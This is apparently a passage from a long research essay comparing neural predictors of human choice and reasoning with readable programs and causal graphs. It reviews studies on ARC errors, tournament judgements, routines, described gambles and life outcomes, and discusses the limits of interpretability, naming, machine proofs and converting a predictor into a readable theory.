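ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. Even a 3 × 3 grid in ten colours allows a billion answers, so an experimenter can't list the options in advance.

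LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for programs that would explain people's wrong answers. Their method, Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis, starts from a correct program for the puzzle, written in a domain-specific language with 160 functions for tasks such as finding, rotating and recolouring objects. A language model sees the correct program and one person's wrong answer, and tries to edit the program until it gives that answer:

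```
for limit in 2, 4, 8:
    repeat 5 times:
        edits = language_model(puzzle, correct_program, wrong_answer, limit)
        candidate = apply(edits, correct_program)
        if run(candidate, new_grid) matches wrong_answer:
            keep candidate
```

The limit is the number of lines the language model may change. In the puzzle about the least common shape, a program that instead picks the rightmost shape reproduces the most frequent wrong answer. That rule fits the puzzle's first two examples but not the third.

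More than 1,700 people had attempted the puzzles. LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids, copies of grids on the screen, and probable slips, such as grids with only one or two wrong cells. This left 7,402 wrong answers to puzzles for which they had a correct program. The method reproduced 3,636 of them, or 49.1 per cent, typically with two different programs for the same answer. On the half of the puzzles with correct programs written by people, it reproduced 52.5 per cent. An exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes reproduced 25.8 per cent of the same answers.

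A few edited lines can rarely produce an arbitrary grid, so about half of these errors probably came from a rule close to the right one. The programs also suggest how people went wrong. On the puzzles with human-written programs, the programs that reproduced errors were 19 per cent shorter than the correct ones. When the language model made similar edits but had to reproduce the correct answer, its programs were only 5 per cent shorter. In about 45 per cent of the reproduced errors, people seem to have based a choice on the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape.

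However, explaining an answer is easier than predicting it, and the language model wrote every program after seeing the answer. A predictive theory has to give the answer a probability before the person draws it. Suppose the language model proposed 100 edited programs without seeing the answer, and 30 of them produced the grid the person later drew. The theory would have given that grid a probability of 0.3, for a score of 1.2 nats. If none of the 100 had produced it, the theory would have given it a probability of 0. LeGris and colleagues did not weight their programs by probability, which this kind of prediction would require.

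They ran one test on new puzzles. They trained classifiers to tell human errors from those of two language models, using only the functions that each edited program had gained or lost. Given one human and one machine error on the same unfamiliar puzzle, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly between 65 and 69 per cent of the time. The programs therefore contain some information about whether a human or a model made an error. We don't know how well they would predict the error itself, and the study has no neural predictor of people's wrong answers for comparison.

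### A new program for each situation

Wong and colleagues did predict judgements that people had not yet given, though on a fixed scale. Participants read short stories about who had beaten whom in tug-of-war, canoe-racing and biathlon tournaments. They then judged how strong certain athletes were, how well those athletes had performed or how hard they had tried in a particular match, and who would win a new match.

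A program that someone has written for tug-of-war can't take account of a shoulder injury unless its author thought of injuries. Wong and colleagues therefore had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a new probabilistic program for each story, a design they call a model synthesis architecture. Llama first translates the match results and the questions into code. It then describes any missing background in English, lists which quantities depend on which, and writes the full program. For a story in which Kay beats Avery but pulls a shoulder muscle, the program works roughly like this:

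```
strength[athlete] = sample(varies widely between athletes)
effort[athlete, match] = sample(tends to be higher for strong athletes)
injured[athlete, match] = sample(bernoulli(0.05))
pull = strength[athlete] * effort[athlete, match]
if injured[athlete, earlier match]:  pull = 0.7 * pull
observe(Kay beat Avery in match 1 and injured[Kay, 1])
```

If Kay has a strength of 80 and makes 90 per cent effort, the program gives a pull of 72 in the first match and about 50 in the next. The computer runs the program many times, keeps the runs that fit the story, and uses those to work out the answers.

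The first experiment, with 78 people, spelled out how strength and effort affect the results. The second, with 80, left most of this to the reader. In the third, 20 people read stories that included remarks made up by other participants, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink. Across the three experiments, the programs' answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. They fitted people's judgements better than Llama's own answers did, whether Llama answered directly or reasoned in words first. The advantage was largest for the stories with made-up remarks, but the programs and Llama did about equally well on the biathlon. Llama on its own sometimes reversed its judgement of an athlete after one surprising result, whereas people and the programs tended to treat the result as a fluke.

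Both approaches used the same language model, so the comparison shows that writing a program made Llama's answers more like people's. It doesn't show that programs match the best neural predictor, because Llama had no training on human judgements, and Wong and colleagues left comparisons with reasoning models and with Centaur to later work. The third experiment also used only nine stories, and Llama's programs handled the order of events poorly until the researchers supplied code for it.

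The theory as a whole is also only partly readable. Anyone can follow the program about Kay's shoulder, but the assumptions that injuries matter and reduce strength by 30 per cent came from Llama. To predict what people will conclude from a different story, someone has to run Llama again. The mixture of theories for gambles has the same problem, but its opaque networks only blend the curves, whereas Llama writes the whole program.

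### Routines as short scripts

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) uses programs to predict what someone will do next. It argues that people often follow routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, and that an observer can predict these without working out anyone's beliefs or goals. Its method, ROTE, gives a language model a short record of someone's actions and has it write many Python scripts that might explain them. ROTE then weights the scripts by how well they fit the record and averages their predictions.

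Each script specifies one action at every step, and ROTE adds noise to allow for the person departing from it. With six possible actions and a noise level of 0.1, the specified action gets a probability of 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.02. If one script predicts every move correctly and another gets a single move wrong, the odds of the first against the second rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.02 = 45. A few observations can therefore be enough to identify a routine.

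In the human test, ten people moved a figure around a small grid with walls and coloured blocks, acting out ten routines such as patrolling or moving in an L shape. Another 25 people watched the first 20 moves of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted about as accurately as these observers. It also beat a neural network trained to imitate behaviour, a planning method that infers goals and beliefs, and a language model that predicted the next action directly. Across all the paper's tests, it outperformed such methods by up to 50 per cent. The human observers were still much better at predicting some routines, including clockwise patrols and moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

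This test favoured programs, because the researchers told people which routine to act out and each routine had a short script. The neural network was trained on recordings of software agents, which may have put it at a disadvantage when it was tested on people. A larger test in simulated homes used language models in place of people, so it provides little evidence about human routines.

Jha and colleagues also varied how strict the format was. In the strictest version, the language model had to describe behaviour as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. This version worked as well as the looser ones on the software agents. For the human players, a version that named the states but left the rest of the code open predicted best, even though the players were trying to follow a script.

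### Gambles described in words

BEAST-GB, which combines a psychological theory with machine learning, has made the best predictions of how people choose between numerical gambles. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) tested whether theory still helps when the gambles contain no numbers. They used a language model to turn the payoffs in 1,000 choice problems into sentences, and about 31 people answered each problem.

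Describing options in words instead of numbers can change which choice is reasonable. In one problem, the first option pays 1 for certain, while the second pays 5 with a probability of 23 per cent and 2 otherwise. Nobody who sees these numbers should take the first option, because the second always pays more. The verbal version described the first option as consistent but without surprisingly high rewards, and the second as suited to risk-takers who want a chance at a larger gain. A cautious person who read only that description could reasonably choose the first.

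Marantz and Plonsky scored each method on 100 new problems. The table gives typical errors, again as the square root of the mean squared error.

| Method | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on described and numerical gambles | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on described gambles only | 11.0 |
| Language model playing the participants | 13.0 |
| Language model playing participants with personalities based on BEAST | 14.8 |
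| Decision trees that use BEAST's features, read from the text | 19.9 |

The fine-tuned network's predictions can't be improved much, because if the true split is 70 to 30, chance alone moves the observed share among 31 people by about 8 points. The version built most directly on theory did far worse, and adding theory to the simulated participants also increased their error. On 104 numerical problems the order was reversed, with an error of 9.7 points for BEAST-GB and 10.2 for a fine-tuned GPT-4o, though a difference that small could be chance.

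The theory probably lost its advantage when a language model converted the text into features. With a numerical gamble, BEAST receives the exact prizes and probabilities. With a described gamble, the language model has to answer questions such as which option is better in the worst case, and it can only pick one option or stay neutral. BEAST often needs the amounts as well. It predicts that many people will give up a guaranteed $10 for a 90 per cent chance of $11, which costs them only ten cents on average. If the gamble cost them three dollars on average, the language model's answers could stay the same, but BEAST's prediction should change.

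The features also leave out tone, although the language model had written some descriptions to stress an option's advantages and others to stress its disadvantages. A theory that uses only the features cannot recover this information, but a network that takes the original sentences as input can learn how people react to them.

Marantz and Plonsky tested only one theory, and they acknowledge that their features may have missed important parts of it. Better features might recover some of the loss. The study also did not include a fully readable theory, because the decision trees that combined the features are opaque. The 9-point difference between the first and last rows of the table therefore does not measure how much performance a fully readable theory would lose.

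### Life outcomes

Researchers have not been able to predict much from people's life histories, even though a life history contains far more information than a described gamble. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, they tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including school grades and material hardship in the household. They used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. All 160 submitted models predicted poorly, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts.

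The usual score for such predictions is R², the share of squared error a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports best scores in the challenge of about 0.2 for several outcomes. The best entries only modestly outperformed a one-line theory, a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

To check whether the six outcomes were an unlucky selection, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes from the same study in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, including neural networks and decision trees, and compared the best one with a regression on a single variable. The best model had a median R² of 0.03, and its median advantage over the regression was 0.01. In the most predictable tenth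 of outcomes, the median R² was 0.35, but the median advantage was only 0.06. The single-variable regression predicted better for 31 per cent of all outcomes.

Cantrell and colleagues found that a regression on two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, predicted height at age 15 as well as the best complex model did, with an R² of 0.62. Height had looked like an exception because a regression on sex alone reached only 0.33. If we treat the complex model as the best possible rule, the theory with one variable is 53 per cent complete and the theory with two is 100 per cent complete.

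Requiring a readable theory therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on these data, mainly because accuracy was already low. This doesn't prove that lives are unpredictable. Researchers can estimate the best possible score for gambles by giving the same problem to many people, but they can't do this for families because no two share the same history. *Predictability of Complex Systems* attributes part of the limit on accuracy to chance events in the years between the data and the outcome. The methods may also have been too weak. Cantrell and colleagues used 2,121 families and did not test pretrained networks such as TabPFN. They expect that complex methods could gain more from government registers, which cover far more people.

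### Simulated individuals

Some researchers give a language model a person's own account of their life and have it answer questions as that person. Park, Zou and colleagues did this for 1,052 real people in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (first titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*). They tested each simulation on held-out questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and divided its accuracy by the rate at which the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the simulation matches 66 per cent, it scores about 83 per cent.

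| What the language model knew about the person | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 74 |
| Survey answers | 82 |
| Interview | 83 |
| Interview and survey answers | 86 |

Every row in the table is a language model rather than a readable theory, so the 12 points between the first and the last measure the value of knowing more about a person. The main comparison in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) also contains no readable theory. It tests language models given about 175 of a person's survey answers against language models given seven demographic facts.

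*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) observes that earlier studies of this kind "compare mainly against other language models and simple guesses", and includes a statistical model in its own tests. On held-out questions, 4.5 per cent of the language model's simulated respondents would have had to answer differently to match the real distribution of answers, compared with 5.1 per cent for the statistical model. This small difference may be smaller still for unfamiliar topics, because the questions came from survey families that the language model had seen in training.

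Nobody has built a probabilistic program or a causal graph to compete with these simulated individuals, so nobody has measured how much predictive accuracy would be lost by requiring one. Building a readable theory from interviews would first require turning a long conversation into variables, and the described gambles show how much that step can lose. Survey answers are already variables, and simulations based on them scored only one point below those based on interviews. Researchers could run a program search on the same people's survey answers and measure the predictive gap between programs and simulations for individuals, using data they already have.

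## What reading a program or a graph can establish

Testing a neural predictor shows how it responds to the tested inputs. Reading an inspectable theory could also establish how it responds to untested ones. How much a reader can establish depends on whether "inspectable" means that the theory's parts have meaningful names, that a person can follow its steps, or that software can prove facts about it.

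### Names

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned researchers against giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". Someone who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they needed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counts the use of such names among the common fallacies in thinking about AI.

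Causal graphs have the same problem. Suppose a survey asks office workers about headaches and bad sleep, and a graph explains the answers by a hidden common cause:

```
stress = 1 with probability 0.5
headache = stress, flipped with probability 0.2
bad_sleep = stress, flipped with probability 0.2
```

The graph predicts that 68 per cent of workers with headaches sleep badly, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. If we rename the hidden variable "caffeine" or "G0034", every prediction about the survey stays the same. Wentworth (2022) makes this point with a version of the wet-lawn graph in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. With new labels, the same mathematics describes how room temperature and exercise affect sleep.

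The hidden variable's name matters once someone acts on the theory. The equations imply that setting the variable to 0 for everyone would cut bad sleep from 50 to 20 per cent. A manager might reduce workloads if the variable is called "stress", or remove the coffee machine if it is called "caffeine", and the survey results don't support one choice over the other.

More data can test whether a hidden variable has the right name. According to the graph, the hidden variable is 1 for 94 per cent of workers who have both problems. If researchers ask those workers about stress and only half report any, the name is probably wrong, even though the predictions about headaches and sleep were right. Names of measured variables are safer, because the survey question fixes what "headache" refers to. Bengio and colleagues expect a misnamed variable to fit badly with everything else that uses the same words.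 That is plausible for a variable connected to hundreds of measurements, but much less plausible for one connected to two.

An English description of a whole theory needs the same caution. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog checks whether a theory's program runs and predicts the data, but not whether the program matches its description. Suppose the description is that people give more weight to more reliable experts, and the program calculates each weight by raising the expert's reliability to a power. If the program allows negative powers, it can give more weight to less reliable experts, which a reader couldn't tell from the description alone. With a power of −1, for example, experts with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 get weights of 1.1 and 1.7.

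### Following the steps

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model transparent, in the strictest sense, if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton notes that this could refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction, which can be very different. A decision tree that needs ten yes-or-no answers for each prediction can contain 1,023 questions in total. Anyone can follow it for one case, but a reader has to know the whole tree to know what it predicts in general. Lipton concludes that no format is readable in itself, and that a very deep tree or a long list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

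Halstead effort, which researchers used to simplify the discovered programs of human choice, measures only the size of the code by counting its symbols, not how often the program repeats a step. For example, one rule halves a number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and stops at 1. The code fits on a line or two. Starting from 26, the rule reaches 1 in ten steps, but from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A reader who understands every symbol may still have to run the program to find out what it does.

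Parameter count is no better a measure of readability. All the programs Wang and colleagues searched through had the same number of fitted parameters, so the Bayesian information criterion would have penalized short and long programs equally.

A more direct test is to show people a model and ask them to predict its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) did this with models that estimate apartment prices from two or eight features. Some participants could see how the model worked, and others saw a black box. In the second experiment, with 750 participants, people who saw a simple, clear model predicted its output more accurately, but they were no better at noticing when it made a sizable mistake. For one apartment, people who saw a clear model estimated the price less accurately than people who saw a black box.

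With larger models, people may not even be able to predict the output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see how a model's prediction and its explanation changed. They then predicted the model's output on new texts only slightly better than chance, and the explanations didn't help. This was true even of a linear model, which simply adds up a weight for each word but has far more weights than anyone can remember.

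Neither experiment used programs that a search had discovered, and papers often call such programs readable without testing them on readers. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) calls its scheduling programs human-readable and leaves tests with people to future work. One of its rules gives priority to the largest remaining workload if

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

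where $AO$ reflects how many operations are available and $ST$ how much their durations vary. Anyone can work out the result for one case. But if $AO$ and $ST$ are both 1, the rule applies when the other three quantities are 0 and stops applying when $AM$ rises to 1, so a summary such as "high availability and low variation" is only roughly right.

Even a test with readers may measure only the easier kind of understanding. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people see a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man and infer its action in each of four trials. The study measures whether people can follow a path through the tree, not whether they know how it would play a whole game.

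Long programs are hard to read reliably even when every line is easy. Suppose a reader has a 99.5 per cent chance of understanding each line correctly, independently of the others. The chance of understanding every line is about 90 per cent for a 20-line program, but about two in a billion for a 4,000-line program, the length of PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge. These figures are too low because readers catch some of their mistakes by running the code, but the chance still falls quickly with length.

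### Would large symbolic models be readable?

Theories of simple choices can fit on a page, but Scientist AI would need theories of almost everything. Several writers on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, have argued that programs or graphs on that scale would be no easier to read than neural networks. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), 1a3orn argues that any model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 has to represent most of what people write about, so it will be complicated whether or not it is made of matrices. 1a3orn also notes that researchers can already read parts of neural networks. They have found single units that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

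One reply to *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* imagines a chatbot that skilled programmers have written by hand in Python, with a chess engine, an algebra package, a syllable counter and a long list of facts. Changing the entry for where penguins live from Antarctica to Canada makes penguins appear in its poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. Nobody could read the whole program, but someone who cared about penguins would only need to read the entry and the code that uses it. Programmers already maintain game engines and operating systems this way.

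I find this a good answer to the argument from size, but it only works if the parts are separate.

If each of 1,000 parts can affect only five others, a reader can check one part by reading six. If any part can affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. Programmers keep parts separate on purpose, but a search that scores only predictions doesn't reward separation. A restricted format would therefore have to require code and also limit which parts can affect each other.

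According to a reply to Wentworth's essay, a program that needs five unlabelled parameters where a network needs 5,000 is clearly easier to read, but if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, nobody can read either. Existing theories of human choice are close to the first case, and a theory of the whole world may be close to the second.

*Research Agenda*, a 2025 proposal for building readable world models, argues that large world models can't be inherently messy, because the human mind can interpret its own. This is weak evidence that a person could read another mind's model, since people can't write down how they recognise a face. The most compact language for describing the world may also be alien to us, in which case a search for short theories would favour unreadable ones.

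In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) doubts that starting from a short program would help. Wyeth speculates that a short, elegant learning algorithm could become intelligent but would modify itself until it looked like noise. One of Wyeth's reasons is Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. The theorem doesn't apply to a theory of one narrow subject, which can be much simpler than a predictor of everything.

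Language models could do much of the reading, since they can go through every line of a long program and explain what each part does. Other software can check some of these explanations. *Scheduling That Speaks* suggests rejecting an explanation if it mentions a concept that isn't in the program or gets the sign of a coefficient wrong. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for human readers can bypass the explanation they are supposed to use. A language model asked what a program of human choice predicts could base its answer on information about people in its training data. One way to detect this is to change a line so that the program predicts something people don't do, and see whether the model's answer changes.

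### What software can prove

Software can establish some facts about a program without anyone reading it, but no method works for every program and every question. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever orders a dose above 10 milligrams. Take any other program, Q, that doesn't order doses, and write:

```
run(Q)
order_dose(20)
```

This program orders the overdose only if Q finishes. The checker would therefore determine whether Q finishes, for any Q, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the argument to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem applies to languages that can express any computation. It doesn't rule out proving a property of a particular program, and a checker can avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know".

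If a program always stops within a fixed number of steps and has finitely many possible inputs, a checker can in principle run it on all of them. This settles any precise question about its outputs, but may take far too long. Each round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible pairs of moves, so a 300-round game has about 10²⁸⁶ possible histories. Limiting the program's running time doesn't remove this difficulty, because even a fast program with 60 yes-or-no inputs has more than 10¹⁸ cases. In general, no known method avoids checking a large share of them.

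A short proof can often cover all the cases at once. Program B, the theory of how people learn the value of two buttons, starts both values at 0 and moves the chosen one halfway towards an outcome of 0 or 1. A number between 0 and 1 stays in that range when it moves halfway towards either end, so both values stay between 0 and 1. With a slope of 2, the probability of choosing either button therefore lies between 12 and 88 per cent, however long the record. If people press a reliably winning button 95 per cent of the time, Program B is wrong, and changing the learning rate cannot fix this. Testing a neural predictor on a million histories would not guarantee that its predictions stay within such limits on the next one.

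Software can also often prove that the probabilities add up to one, that a prediction doesn't use the choice it is meant to predict, and that a larger prize never makes a gamble less attractive. In prospect theory, the last of these follows directly if the curve for outcomes always rises and the probability weights are never negative. Reichman and colleagues note that this kind of property is notoriously hard to certify for a neural network. For some types of network, even determining whether the output is ever nonzero is intractable.

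Researchers sometimes use tests where a proof would be safer. For example, Kwon and colleagues' filter tests only randomly chosen moments in the record to see whether a program looks ahead. If a program looks ahead on one choice in a thousand, 100 such tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A restricted language can rule out looking ahead by construction, just as the rules against likelihood hacking rule out that kind of hacking.

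Software can quickly check whether a path of arrows in a causal graph leads from one variable to another, even among a hundred thousand variables. If no path leads from "the user's opinion" to "the reported answer", the theory implies that changing the opinion never changes the answer. This proof depends on both variables being what their names suggest, so machine checking doesn't remove the naming problem.

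### Programs that fit equally well

Reading a program shows how that program works, but people may work differently. Suppose that in one program, people follow the win-stay rule 80 per cent of the time and otherwise break it. In another, they follow the rule 60 per cent of the time and otherwise press a random button. A random press agrees with the rule half the time, so the second program also predicts 80 per cent agreement. The two programs give every possible record of choices the same probability, although one explains departures from the rule as slips and the other as inattention. Telling them apart would require another kind of data, such as response times.

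Approximate ties are common too. AutoCog's diminishing-returns and threshold theories had the same average error. Wang and colleagues caution that the programs they discovered may not match the real causes of behaviour. One response is to look at many programs that fit well and trust only what they have in common. This works better if the search covered very different programs, because variations on one idea will agree with each other whether or not the idea is right.

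Reading is more useful when programs agree on past data but differ elsewhere. For example, a program might contain a line that reverses its predictions after the thousandth choice. Removing that line would not change the program's score on 300-choice records, so no test on those records could reveal the line, but a reader could see it in the code.

Programs that model people raise a special difficulty, because predicting someone often means working out what they want and how they will pursue it. Such a program often contains a planner, which an auditor can find easily if it is written with a stated goal and a search over actions. The rock-paper-scissors programs also state their models of the opponent explicitly. But the same behaviour can be written without a visible goal. The Church program that decides when to move on a red light could be replaced by a table giving the probability of moving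 for each position and number of turns left. With six positions and ten turns, the table would contain only 60 probabilities. Finding a planner doesn't show that it is dangerous, since a good theory of people should represent their goals. The auditor has to work out whether the planner only predicts a person's actions or also influences which answers the system gives.

### Networks inside programs

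When a program calls a neural network, the reader can't read that part but can still learn something from the code around it. In the mixture of theories for gambles, a network blends two utility curves, with weights that add up to one. If one curve counts losses at face value and the other counts them double, a coin flip to win $100 or lose $50 is worth $25 under the first and nothing under the second. If the probabilities are used unchanged, the blended value has to lie between these two figures, whatever the network does. But the network alone determines where in that range the value falls, and therefore whether the theory predicts that someone would accept the gamble for a $10 fee.

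*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* treats this as a question of how hard to push for readability. If a program search can freely add neural modules, the result is almost as messy as an ordinary network, but without any the system may be too weak to be useful. The essay says something in between might work. The results on human choice suggest that the best balance depends on the task. Discovered programs without networks came close to neural predictors on bandit tasks, but the most accurate theories of gambles and matrix games included a neural network.

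### Converting a predictor into a readable theory

Another approach is to train an accurate network first and then convert it into a readable theory. Reichman and colleagues argue that this conversion can be computationally intractable even when an equally accurate readable theory exists. For the buyer who wants a certain number of listed features in a car, finding the list is NP-hard, while finding equally accurate weights is easy. A fast method for converting any accurate set of weights into an equally accurate list would therefore give a fast way to find the list. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no such method exists.

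The result holds only if the readable theory must take a form fixed in advance, here a list of equally weighted features and a threshold. That form must be hard to fit while some less readable form is easy to fit. The result rules out only a conversion method that works for every possible data set and stays fast as the number of features grows. It doesn't rule out a method that usually works, or an exhaustive search when there are few features.

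In the car example, the easy half also requires a set of weights that fits the data perfectly. Human choices are too noisy for that, so the proof doesn't apply directly to the data sets on gambles or bandit tasks. Reichman and colleagues say that similar reasoning applies when the aim is to minimize error, but finding the best weights can then also be hard.

Some readable forms are easy to fit. Reichman and colleagues give the example of exponential discounting, in which each period of delay reduces a payment's value by the same proportion. Limiting size can make fitting harder, because it is NP-hard in general to determine whether any classifier below a given size fits a data set.

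Querying the predictor can also help. If it reproduced the buyer's rule exactly, someone could start with a car that has every feature and remove features one at a time until it predicted a rejection. Restoring the last feature would leave a car with exactly as many listed features as the buyer requires, so removing another feature would cause a rejection only if that feature was listed. They could then test each missing feature by swapping it in for a listed one. For 60 features, this takes at most about 120 queries.

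This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because a trained predictor is only accurate on cars like those in its training data. The questions may involve very unusual cars, and a few wrong answers could produce the wrong list. Researchers can put the same questions to people instead, though their answers are noisy. Reichman and colleagues suggest a similar way to model how people decide, using finite-state machines. A known method can learn these machines efficiently by choosing its own questions.
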